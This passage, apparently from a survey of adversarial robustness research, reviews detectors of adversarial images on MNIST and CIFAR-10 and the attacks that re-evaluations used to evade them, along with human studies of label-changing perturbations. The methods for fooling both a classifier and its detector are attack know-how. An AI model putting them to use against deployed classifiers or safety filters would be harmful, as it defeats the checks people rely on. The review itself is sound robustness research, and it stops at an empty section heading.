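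### How they measured 4.40 and 5.65

The AUC tests measure how well the detectors perform against attacks within a distortion budget. To compare the detectors with earlier work, Yin and colleagues also measured the L2 distortion needed to evade the generative version. They report a mean of 4.40 for the detectors trained at L∞ 0.3 and 5.65 for those trained at 0.5. They took the previous best to be 3.68, Carlini and Wagner's figure for dropout uncertainty, but Carlini and Wagner had also reported 3.81 for kernel density.

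A distortion of 4.40 is equivalent to flipping about 19 pixels completely or changing every pixel by 0.16. A distortion of 5.65 is equivalent to flipping 32 pixels or changing every pixel by 0.20. Perturbing these detectors' inputs also tends to bring out features of the target digit, so some of the resulting images may no longer be adversarial examples in the usual sense.

The L∞ values refer only to training. If the means had come from an attack with an L∞ limit, they would say little about the smallest L2 distortion, because such an attack has no reason to keep L2 low. But an appendix to the paper describes a search without any L∞ limit, which minimises

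−max{h_i(x′) : i ≠ y} + c · ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The search is therefore a minimum-distortion attack in L2, like Carlini and Wagner's. But here c multiplies the distance instead of the attack's loss, so the binary search raises c after a success and lowers it after a failure, the reverse of theirs. Yin and colleagues ran 20 rounds with 1,000 gradient steps each. They counted an attempt as a success if a wrong digit had the highest score and that score exceeded the threshold.

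The search can change individual pixels by more than 0.3, so it can leave the region the detectors were trained on. If the first set of detectors withstands attacks within 0.3, nearly all the successful perturbations must have changed at least one pixel by more than that. The AUC results are consistent with this. The digit-0 detector trained at L∞ 0.3 had an AUC of 0.9996 within that budget, but 0.964 against attacks with an L2 budget of 5.0. A detector trained for that L2 budget had an AUC of 0.996 against the same attacks. Evading it might also have required a larger minimum L2 distortion, but Yin and colleagues give the mean only for the two sets trained under L∞.

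So the three means are all in L2, and all come from searches for small changes. They differ in several other respects:

| | Dropout uncertainty | Trained at L∞ 0.3 | Trained at L∞ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Carlini and Wagner | Yin and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
| Mean L2 | 3.68 | 4.40 | 5.65 |
| Wrong label | Chosen beforehand | Any | Any |
| False alarm rate | Below 1% | 5% | 5% |
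| Attack success | 98% | 100% | 94.55% |

The difference in targets makes Yin and colleagues' detectors look weaker by comparison, because a targeted attack on them would need a distortion of more than 4.40 or 5.65. On the undefended network in the 2016 Carlini–Wagner paper, the mean distortion was 1.36 for the easiest target and 1.76 for a random one. If the ratio were the same for dropout uncertainty, evading it with the easiest label would take about 2.8, and the gap between it and Yin and colleagues' detectors would be considerably wider than in the table.

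At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the system rejects 500 of the 10,000 natural test digits, while an ordinary convolutional network mislabels about 60. A threshold that rejected only 1 per cent would also accept more adversarial images, so evading the system would take less distortion, though Yin and colleagues do not report how much less.

The search probably overstates the minimum distortion needed to evade the detector. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner penalty, Yin and colleagues' loss keeps rewarding a higher detector score after the image has passed the threshold, and only the weight c limits how far the search goes.

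Adjusting c cannot always correct this. Suppose the highest wrong-class score is −5 for the original digit, 3.7 for an image at a distance of 4, and 15 for an image at a distance of 5. With a threshold of 3.6, the attacker needs only the image at distance 4. But the objective is lowest at distance 5 when c is below 0.8 and at the original digit when c is above 0.8. No value of c makes it lowest at distance 4, so the search would report 5.

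The step size may have added to the error. Yin and colleagues list a step size of 1.0 for pixels on a 0-to-1 scale. They use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each pixel by about the full step size. A search that starts by moving pixels across their whole range may end some way from the nearest adversarial example.

The 94.55 per cent success rate also suggests a weak search, since the attack had no distortion limit. The results table nevertheless presents both sets of detectors as fully evaded. The paper does not say how the mean accounts for failed attacks. If the mean excludes them, it probably omits some of the hardest digits.

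The experiment has no undefended baseline, so these figures do not give a proper distortion ratio. The untargeted attack by He and colleagues needed a mean distortion of 1.38 on an undefended network. Dividing the figures by 1.38 gives rough ratios of about 3.2 and 4.1. These apply to a complete replacement of the classifier, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the attack probably used more distortion than it needed.

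### A better loss on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined the method in 2020, along with twelve other defences. They initially expected it to resist their attacks, because the detectors were simple networks with no sign of unusable gradients and Yin and colleagues had designed their own detector-aware attack. The weakness was in that attack's loss function.

The integrated version accepts or rejects an image using only the detector for the classifier's current label. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack raises the highest score among all wrong-class detectors, which may belong to a different label. For example, if the classifier reads an altered 7 as a 1 while the detector for 9 has the highest wrong-class score, the attack uses its budget to raise the score for 9, which doesn't affect whether an image labelled "1" is accepted.

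The loss for the generative version has a related problem, because it can improve without changing the predicted class. Suppose an image of a 7 has scores of 8 for h₇ and −2 for h₁. A perturbation that adds 10 to both scores raises h₁ to 8, well above a threshold of 3.6, and improves the loss by 10. But h₇ rises to 18, so the system still classifies the image as a 7. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an attacker with an unlimited budget could maximise this loss and fail.

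Their replacement chooses a wrong label t in advance. Against the integrated version, it first raises the margin

Z(x′)ₜ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t}

until it reaches a small constant κ, and then raises h_t alone. The constant keeps the classifier from slipping back to another label while the attack works on the detector. For the generative version, the attack uses the same procedure with the detectors' own scores in place of Z. It therefore pushes down the highest competing score, usually that of the true class, as well as raising the target's.

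They ran the attack for 100 steps on each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. They had considered a simpler correction, raising the score of whichever detector matched the classifier's current label, but decided against it because the label can change during the search, which wastes any progress on the previous detector.

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10, using detectors that Yin and colleagues released. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255, and the false alarm rate was 5 per cent. Robust accuracy here is the share of attacked images that the system either rejects or labels correctly.

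| Version | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts reduced accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much larger reduction was unlikely because both the defence and their attack were simple. So the detectors provide some protection on CIFAR-10, but considerably less than the first evaluation suggested.

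The training objective keeps wrong-class detectors from accepting altered digits, but does nothing to keep the right detector's score high when an attacker alters a digit of its own class. An attacker can therefore lower h₇ on a 7 more easily than raise h₁, and both changes help the attacker in the generative version. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training every detector on perturbed versions of every image might make the defence more robust.

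Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the MNIST detectors, so their results provide no corrected values for 4.40 and 5.65. But for the generative version, the search that produced those values used the loss they criticised, with a distance penalty added. Any part of a perturbation that raises the true digit's score along with the wrong one adds distortion without helping the attack. The revised version of the paper that reports the two values refers readers to Tramèr and colleagues' evaluation but keeps both. The values are best treated as upper bounds, and a targeted search over the nine wrong labels would probably find smaller changes.

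### Comparison with an adversarially trained classifier

A defender willing to run an attack at every training step could train a single robust classifier instead of detectors, as Mądry and colleagues did. Yin and colleagues compared this classifier with their generative version, both trained on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3. They used attacks of 100 steps of size 0.01 and counted an attacked digit as an error only if the system accepted it with a wrong label.

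The classifier labelled 98.4 per cent of natural digits correctly. Its error rate was 8 per cent at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, and 94.1 per cent at ε = 0.4. The generative version remained robust at 0.4, partly because it could reject an image and so did not have to label it correctly.

That difference also makes the test uneven. Raising the generative version's threshold reduces its errors but rejects more natural digits. Yin and colleagues plot the classifier as a single point, without letting it reject low-confidence images. At the threshold they used for the L2 measurements, the generative version accepts only 95 per cent of natural digits, fewer than the classifier labels correctly. The attack on the generative version also used the untargeted loss that Tramèr and colleagues later improved on.

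On CIFAR-10, that improvement changed the ranking. Yin and colleagues measured an error rate of 53 per cent, or a robust accuracy of 47 per cent, for the adversarially trained classifier at the 8/255 limit. The generative version seemed better at 55 per cent, but its accuracy was only 37 per cent under the targeted attack. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that it performs worse than full adversarial training.

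The same reversal could happen on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the classifier's error rate is 8 per cent and a detector could improve on it only slightly. It is much less likely at ε = 0.4, where the classifier gets only 6 per cent of attacked digits right. A stronger attack would have to defeat the generative version on nearly every digit to reduce its accuracy to that level.

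## Generative and reconstruction-based detectors

Yin and colleagues trained each of their detectors to separate one digit from altered images of the other nine. A detector can instead use a model of what each digit looks like, which can be trained without adversarial examples. When the classifier labels an image "1", the model generates the 1 that best matches the image, and the detector rejects the image if the match is poor. It should therefore reject an altered 7 that still looks like a 7. To evade the detector, the attacker should have to draw part of a 1 into the image, but if people also read the result as a 1, it is no longer an adversarial example.

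A short calculation shows how far this reasoning goes. Let x be the original digit, x′ the altered one, r the model's reconstruction of x′, and θ the largest error the detector accepts. An accepted image satisfies ‖r − x′‖₂ ≤ θ, and the triangle inequality then gives

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ‖r − x‖₂ − θ.

Suppose the reconstruction r is a clear 1 at an L2 distance of 7 from the original image, which shows a 7, and θ is 4. The attacker has to change the image by at least 3. But an image changed by exactly 3 is closer to the original than to r, so it need not look like a 1. The formula also doesn't guarantee that r is a clear 1. The attacker influences the reconstruction as well as the image, and may find a smudged reconstruction much closer to the original.

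### Capsule reconstructions

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built a reconstruction-based detector from a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers. The last layer has one capsule for each digit. The length of a capsule's vector gives the network's confidence in that digit, and the entries describe how the digit is drawn, such as its slant. The detector sets every vector except the predicted digit's to zero, and a second network reconstructs the image from the result. The detector then measures the L2 distance between the reconstruction and the input. It flags inputs whose distance exceeds the 95th percentile for natural images, which gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

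*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks of the same size. One convolutional network reconstructs the image from a group of hidden units reserved for the predicted digit, and the other reconstructs it from the whole last hidden layer. All three networks mislabelled fewer than 1 per cent of natural MNIST digits.

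Qin and colleagues attacked the detector with an adapted form of projected gradient descent, using an L∞ budget of 0.3. One kind of step raises the classification loss, and another reduces the distance between the image and its reconstruction from the currently predicted digit. A weight β divides the step size between the two. The researchers chose the β that got the most examples past each network's detector.

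In the table, "undetected" is the share of all attacked digits that the network misclassified and the detector accepted. Targeted attacks used a random wrong label.

| Network | Attack | Targeted: success | Targeted: undetected | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | Gradient descent, detector-unaware | 86% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Capsule | Carlini–Wagner, detector-unaware | 99% | 2% | 100% | 19% |
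| Capsule | Gradient descent, detector-aware | 50.7% | 33.7% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| Convolutional, predicted digit's units | Gradient descent, detector-aware | 98.6% | 68.1% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Convolutional, whole layer | Gradient descent, detector-aware | 95.5% | 71.2% | 95.1% | 70.5% |

The capsule detector caught every successful example from ordinary gradient descent, probably because that attack makes large, scattered changes that the reconstruction cannot reproduce. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes smaller changes, and its untargeted version evaded the detector on 19 per cent of digits without taking it into account. Qin and colleagues did not report a detector-aware version of that attack or the smallest distortion needed to evade the detector, so a distortion ratio cannot be calculated from their results.

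The capsule network's untargeted success rate of 37.9 per cent is probably well below what an attacker could achieve. An untargeted attack can use any of nine wrong labels, so it should succeed on every digit for which at least one targeted attack works. The untargeted rate could be close to the targeted rate of 33.7 per cent only if, for most digits, targeted attacks worked with nearly all nine labels or with none. On the last network in the table, the untargeted attack did slightly worse than the targeted one, which could not happen if both searches were thorough. Using one β for all images also limits the attack, since the best balance may differ from digit to digit.

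In a capsule network, lower capsules "vote" for the output vectors, and a repeated calculation called routing decides how much each vote counts. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, conjecture that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs. Their attack skips routing and uses the average of the votes instead. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 4.83 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent under the ordinary attack. They report that combining it with the detector-aware attack bypasses the reconstruction test.

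Attackers without access to the network did much worse. When Qin and colleagues prepared detector-aware MNIST examples on a second capsule network of the same design, 1.0 per cent of targeted and 2.4 per cent of untargeted attacks went undetected.

### Images that resemble the target

Frosst and colleagues found that their detector-aware attack typically had to make an image resemble the target class before a capsule network would misclassify it. They showed ten photographs of house numbers that the attack had altered to make the network read them as 0, and several did look like 0s. Qin and colleagues randomly sampled undetected adversarial examples from the same dataset and judged that many of those made for the capsule network resembled 0s, but few of those made for ordinary convolutional networks did.

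Qin and colleagues also compared attack success rates for each pair of classes in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With the capsule network, success varied widely between pairs, far more than with the convolutional networks, and was much higher for classes that look alike. They conclude that capsule networks rely on features closer to those people use.

In both papers, the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, and neither gives a count for MNIST. The resemblance Qin and colleagues saw could also come from their attack as well as from the detector, because a weak attack succeeds mainly where little change is needed, such as turning a 4 into a 9. Its successes will often look like the target, even if a better attack could turn the 4 into a 0 without making it look like a 0.

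### Generative classifiers

A reconstruction detector leaves the classification to another part of the network. A generative classifier uses its model of the digits to choose the label as well. It estimates how probable the image x is for each label y and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built several such classifiers from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector of hidden variables and reconstruct it from that vector. In their most robust model, one decoder reconstructs the image from the hidden vector η and another predicts the label. For each candidate label k, the model draws ten hidden vectors and gives each a score:

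score = −‖x − x*‖₂² + log p(k | η) + log p(η) − log q(η | x, k).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction x*. The second is high if the label decoder assigns k a high probability. The last two compare how likely η is in general with how likely the encoder is to produce it for this image and label. The logit for k is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the ten draws.

Li and colleagues proposed three ways to reject an image, each with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The marginal test rejects an image that is improbable under the model as a whole, and the joint test rejects one that is improbable together with its predicted label. The divergence test looks only at the ten output probabilities. If m is the average list of probabilities for training images with the same predicted label, the test rejects x when

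Σᵢ mᵢ log( mᵢ / p(i | x) )

is too large. Suppose images labelled "1" get an average probability of 0.99 for "1" and 0.01 for "7". An image with 0.98 and 0.02 has a divergence of 0.003, while a borderline one with 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.64. Extreme confidence also raises the divergence. If the probability of "7" falls to one in a billion, it is 0.15.

The divergence test never checks whether the image looks like a digit, so it would work just as well with an ordinary classifier. It was still the most effective of the three tests against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. With the attack set to c = 10, it caught 91 to 96 per cent of the examples that fooled the four generative classifiers, compared with 11 to 21 per cent for the marginal test and 22 to 34 per cent for the joint test. Li and colleagues attribute many of these successes to ambiguous digits, such as 4s altered to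 resemble 9s. The attack also used κ = 0, so it kept reducing the distortion rather than making the mistake more confident. This leaves the output probabilities close to a tie, which makes the examples easy for the divergence test to catch.

The paper also reports a detector-aware attack with an L∞ budget of 0.2, which adds a penalty with weight λ for failing the test. These are the results for the joint test on the paper's most robust model. The last column is the share of digits misclassified multiplied by the share of those that went undetected.

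| Weight λ | Accuracy | Detection rate for successful attacks | Undetected successes, share of all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

As λ rises, the detector catches fewer of the successful attacks, but the classifier labels more digits correctly. The share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector still more than tripled between λ = 0 and λ = 1, and choosing λ separately for each image could only raise it. Li and colleagues nevertheless took the trade-off as evidence that the attack cannot defeat both together.

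Part of the trade-off may come from the attack's objective. In the published formula, the penalty uses the same label y as the classification term, where y has to be the true label. If the code did the same, the penalty for the joint test favoured images that were more probable as the original digit, which worked against misclassification. The marginal test doesn't depend on a label, and an attack aimed at it with λ = 0.1 got 33 per cent of digits past both the classifier and that test, compared with 11 per cent for λ = 0.

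### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same model, combined with the divergence test, using an L∞ budget of 0.3. After a few standard attacks failed, they tried random perturbations, and a few thousand attempts brought the model's accuracy below 50 per cent. This worked because the model draws hidden vectors at random. When they submitted an unaltered test digit repeatedly, the model misread it 5 to 10 per cent of the time.

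An attacker can therefore fool the classifier without distorting the image by submitting it repeatedly. If a digit has a 5 per cent chance of being misread each time, ten submissions give a 40 per cent chance of at least one error. If the chance is 10 per cent each time, ten submissions give a 65 per cent chance. Drawing more hidden vectors would reduce the problem but slow classification.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared the four terms in the score and found that only the label decoder's term mattered, because the other three hardly differed between candidate labels. This makes sense, since the image decoder receives the hidden vector but not the label. In practice, the model's decision depended almost entirely on a network that predicts a label, much as in an ordinary classifier, rather than on which digit best reproduced the image.

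They attacked only that term with projected gradient descent, averaging over 100 hidden vectors so that the examples would work despite the randomness. This reduced accuracy to below 5 per cent, whereas Li and colleagues' gradient descent had left it at 32.5 per cent with the same budget. The divergence test detected only 20 per cent of the new attacks, although they were not designed to evade it.

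Tramèr and colleagues tried to fool the classifier and detector together by matching the model's internal values for a natural image of another class. The resulting MNIST examples each fooled both on about 90 per cent of attempts. To check whether the model's random sampling caused the remaining failures, they fixed the seed so that the model always drew the same hidden vectors. Fixing the seed did not affect the model's accuracy. They then repeated the attack on the label term, stopping once an image also passed the detector, and succeeded on every digit.

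The original results therefore made the system look much harder to evade than it was. However, Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the divergence test, not the marginal and joint tests. Unlike the divergence test, those two check how well the image fits the model, and they caught 84 and 92 per cent of successful examples from Li and colleagues' own gradient descent at this budget. The re-evaluation does not show how much distortion it takes to evade them.

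### Analysis by synthesis

The model in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) relies more directly on reconstruction. It has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each one for the hidden vector z that explains the image best, starting from the best of 8,000 random points and taking 50 gradient steps. The score for digit y is

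max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − D(z) ],

where G_y(z) is the image that the model for digit y draws from z, σ sets how heavily reconstruction error counts, and D(z) penalises unusual hidden vectors. The digit with the highest score becomes the label. A constant added in the final step keeps the model's confidence low when no digit fits well. Schott and colleagues call this analysis by synthesis.

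The figures below are the median distortions, over all test digits, needed to produce any wrong label when the model could not reject images. They combine the best result from many attacks.

| Model | Natural accuracy | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Same, with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
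| Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Same, with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

Compared with the ordinary network, analysis by synthesis roughly doubled the L2 distortion, nearly tripled the L∞ distortion and multiplied the number of changed pixels by 2.4. Unlike adversarial training, it helped under all three measures. Rounding the pixels raised its L∞ distortion to 0.44, but rounding alone raised the ordinary network's from 0.08 to 0.34.

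These medians could still be too high. The model finds z by searching, so an attacker cannot compute gradients through it in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. They used attacks that need no gradients, attacks that estimate gradients numerically, and one designed for this model. The best single attack gave a median L2 distortion of 2.4, and combining all of them lowered it only to 2.3. But the choice of attack can make a large difference. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median above 5 for their own network, but one of these attacks reduced it to 1.4.

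Schott and colleagues also calculated a distortion below which the L2 attack must fail. Let a be the image's distance from the best reconstruction of the true digit, and d its distance from the best reconstruction of any other digit. A perturbation of size ε can raise a by at most ε and lower d by at most ε, so if D(z) is ignored, the label cannot change while ε is below (d − a)/2. For example, if a is 3 and d is 5, the label cannot change while ε is below 1. The full calculation gave a mean bound of 0.69 over the test set, assuming the search always finds the best reconstruction. The smallest perturbation that changes the label could therefore be well below the distances the attacks found.

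*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares several MNIST defences, including analysis by synthesis. It takes that model's accuracy under attack from Schott and colleagues' paper and treats the figure as an upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise to test whether their attack on generative classifiers also works on analysis by synthesis.

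Many of the adversarial examples that Schott and colleagues show for this model look like something between two digits. This is the best evidence on MNIST that modelling each digit forces an attacker to change the image's meaning, because the model compares reconstructions and the attacks were varied. But some of the resemblance may come from the attacks. The one designed for this model repeatedly blends the image with a reconstruction of another digit, so its examples would resemble that digit even if fooling the model did not require it.

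### Evading detection without changing the digit

Detectors built from generative models tend to force attacks to use more distortion. In experiments with other generative classifiers, *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) reports that attacks needed more noise when they put more weight on fooling the detector, and more still when the classifier modelled its images better. But the added distortion does not necessarily turn every undetected image into another digit.

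Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why a test like Li and colleagues' joint test can be weak. With ten labels, a classifier is 99.999 per cent certain once the right label's log-probability leads every other by about 14. The log-probability of an image is in the thousands and varies between natural images by much more than 14. An unaltered 7 paired with the label "1" can therefore score within the normal range for 1s, in which case an attacker can change the label without making the image look like a 1.

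They also prove that a nearly perfect model can fail. Their counterexample has two classes in a high-dimensional space. Almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, with a small part inside radius 1. Class 1 lies mostly further out, with an even smaller part inside radius 1, so a point there almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model matches class 1's distribution exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

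In 784 dimensions with Δ = 0.01, only 1.01⁻⁷⁸⁴, or 0.04 per cent, of the volume of the ball of radius 1.01 lies within radius 1. The model therefore assigns class 0 almost no probability there, and labels such points class 1 if class 1's share is larger. An attacker can cause almost any point of class 0 to be misclassified by moving it inwards by at most 0.01, although its true class is unchanged. The move also makes the point more probable under the model, so a test for improbable inputs accepts it. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but does not show that MNIST data are distributed this way.

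Their MNIST experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained two generative classifiers and counted how often an attack could fool the classifier and pass a test for improbable images while changing the original image by an L2 distance of no more than 1.5. A detector-aware version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 17 per cent of digits for one classifier and 14 per cent for the other. The boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's labels and was not designed to evade the detector, succeeded on 43 and 36 per cent.

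When Fetaya and colleagues modified the boundary attack to account for the detector, its success rate fell to zero. This doesn't show that the detector can't be evaded, since the simpler attack had already found images that passed. The modified attack started from a real image of the target digit and had to reach the original through images that the detector accepted. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that it failed because the detector rejected the blends in between. The simpler attack evaded one of the detectors on 43 per cent of digits with changes no larger than fully flipping two or three pixels, which probably turned few of those digits into others. From the modified attack alone, evasion would have seemed to require turning the image into a different digit.

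## What people notice and when the digit itself changes

People may see an altered digit as unaltered, as altered but still the same digit, as a different digit, or as unreadable. A change that makes people read a different digit is a label-changing perturbation, and the result is no longer an adversarial example.

To find these thresholds, researchers have to ask people whether an image has been altered and, separately, what digit it shows. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked 330 participants whether images had been altered. Each participant saw one untouched and one heavily altered image as a guide, then judged 50 more. These were ten pictures, each shown in its original form and in copies with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The pictures came from 200 classes, so they were not digits.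 The MNIST studies in this section asked people which digit they saw, or which digit they thought a machine had seen.

### Judging by eye

Detector papers usually print a few altered digits and describe how they look, but the descriptions don't agree. Carlini and Wagner would have expected people to notice a distortion that He and colleagues called small. *SparseFool* (2018), which presents an attack that changes few pixels, also judges visibility on MNIST from its own figure. It describes the sparsest changes as imperceptible or easy to ignore, and says the distortion becomes more noticeable as more pixels change.

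Researchers compute distortion instead of asking people what they notice partly because asking people is slow and expensive. A program can compute the distortion of thousands of images in seconds, and an attack can minimise it by gradient descent. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes that most attacks use an Lp norm (the family that includes L0, L1, L2 and L∞) as a substitute for human perception, and says the assumption behind this is not well founded.

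Some researchers also think visibility is the wrong thing to measure. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says it is a common misconception that perturbations are kept small to make them imperceptible. Evaluators want to test a classifier on images that nobody has labelled, so they assume any image close enough to a labelled digit has the same label. The budget should then be as large as possible without changing the digit, however visible the perturbation is.

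### Altered digits that people still read correctly

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which introduced the saliency-map attack, includes an early study of how people read altered digits. The 349 participants still classified 90 per cent of the altered MNIST digits correctly when less than 14.29 per cent of the pixels, or up to 112 of 784, had changed. The main version of the attack raises each chosen pixel to full brightness, so changing 112 pixels could produce an L2 distortion of up to √112, or 10.6. A typical successful attack changed only 32 pixels, for an L2 distortion of at most 5.7.

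The experiment only showed that the digits stayed readable. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation, because someone can see a scatter of white dots around a 7 and still call it a 7.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) tested whether people can make use of such changes. In one of its experiments, 200 people saw 100 distorted MNIST digits, one at a time, and tried to pick the label that a machine had given each one. Agreement with the machine was above chance for 89 per cent of the participants and 73 per cent of the images. Above-chance agreement can still mean choosing a different label from the machine's most of the time, but people could not have done even this well if the changes had been invisible to them.

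### The same number of pixels with opposite results

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared two ways of changing about the same number of pixels. They altered 75 MNIST digits with the saliency-map attack, which succeeded on 68. A member of the team also edited all 75 by hand, trying to mislead both people and the network with as few changed pixels as possible. The network was the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues. Three separate groups, totalling 201 people, labelled the images. Each person saw 25 images, shown at three sizes because the originals are small.

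| Digits shown | Participants | Mean pixels changed | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73 | 0 | 95% |
| Saliency-map attack | 59 | 38 | 97% |
| Edited by hand | 69 | 35 | 3% |

The attack had no measurable effect on which digit people read, but the hand edits almost always changed it. By majority vote, people read none of the hand-edited digits correctly. Their confidence was high, at 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5, so they were probably seeing clear digits of another class. The mean L2 distortion was at most 6.2 for the attack and 5.9 for the hand edits, since no pixel can change by more than 1.

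Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Slightly rotating or shifting a small colour photograph can produce an L2 distance of more than 15 while the picture looks almost the same, and edits as small as those made by a known attack can change what people see.

They tested L2 and L∞ only on CIFAR-10. People labelled 93 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. At an L2 of 6, they labelled 89 per cent correctly when the perturbation was designed to preserve the photographs' appearance and 57 per cent when it was designed to disrupt it. The researchers chose 6 themselves because they had found no published limit for an invisible L2 change. The figure doesn't carry over to MNIST, because an L2 of 6 spread evenly changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.11 but each of the 784 pixels in a digit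 by 0.21.

### Turning one digit into another automatically

Hand edits depend on the editor's skill. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) wrote a program to make label-changing perturbations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reported the same human study in extended form.

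To turn an 8 into another digit by changing few pixels, the program searches the training digits of other classes for the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. If the closest match is a 3, the program marks every pixel where the two images differ by more than half and groups the marked pixels into clusters. One cluster might be the left side of the 8's upper loop, which must be removed to make a 3, while another might only be a difference in stroke width. The program tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a real digit. Dropping the unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful examples had a median of 25 changed pixels. When the limit is on L∞ distortion, the program blends the original towards a chosen digit of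 another class as far as the limit allows.

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the participants agreed on a label different from the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limits.

| Change | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automatic, median of 25 pixels | 55% |
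| Automatic, L∞ 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L∞ 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, L∞ 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L∞ 0.4 | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90 per cent agreed on the other two.

Some of the figures for altered digits are inconsistent. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues say that, of the 100 digits with few changed pixels, 55 changed label, 34 kept it and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, although its table lists 55 per cent. For L∞ 0.3, the 2019 text gives 14 per cent and the table 21 per cent. The tables may count every digit whose most common label changed, even without 70 per cent agreement. If so, the figures that require that agreement are 48 and 14 per cent.

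These rates are minimums. At L∞ 0.4, a person with an image editor changed more than twice as many digits as the program did, so a better program would presumably change more.

The researchers also gave the successful examples to classifiers. Among those with few changed pixels, an undefended network gave people's new label for 80 per cent, and analysis by synthesis with rounded pixels did so for 47 per cent. At an L∞ distortion of 0.4, the figures were 51 per cent and 8 per cent. In Schott and colleagues' tests, fooling the analysis-by-synthesis model took a median of 36 changed pixels, or a median L∞ distortion of 0.44. Changes of that size are enough to turn many digits into others. Part of the model's apparent strength therefore comes from not changing its label when a redrawn stroke has changed the digit.

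A proof of robustness doesn't remove this problem. One classifier is proven to keep at least 87 per cent accuracy under any change up to L∞ 0.4, but its labels matched people's labels on 12 per cent of the hand-made examples at that limit.

A detector can also mistake a real change of digit for an attack. If someone redraws an 8 as a clear 3 and the classifier labels it 3, a detector that rejects the image raises the distortion required for evasion, even though people and the classifier agree on the digit.

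### Newer studies

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) collected far more human data on ambiguous digits. The researchers generated 20,000 images designed to be hard to classify and asked 400 people which number each one showed. After excluding 154 participants who failed control questions, they had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, about six per image. Their dataset, variMNIST, records how answers are distributed across the ten digits, so it can represent an image that half of people read as a 4 and half as a 9, which a single label-changing threshold would hide. But the images weren't made by altering particular digits, so the answers can't be matched to a distortion.

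*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* studies large, visible changes that make an image unrecognisable to people while a classifier still labels it correctly. The experiments include MNIST, but the human test, a pilot with five people, used CIFAR-10.

### The sparse Fourier defence

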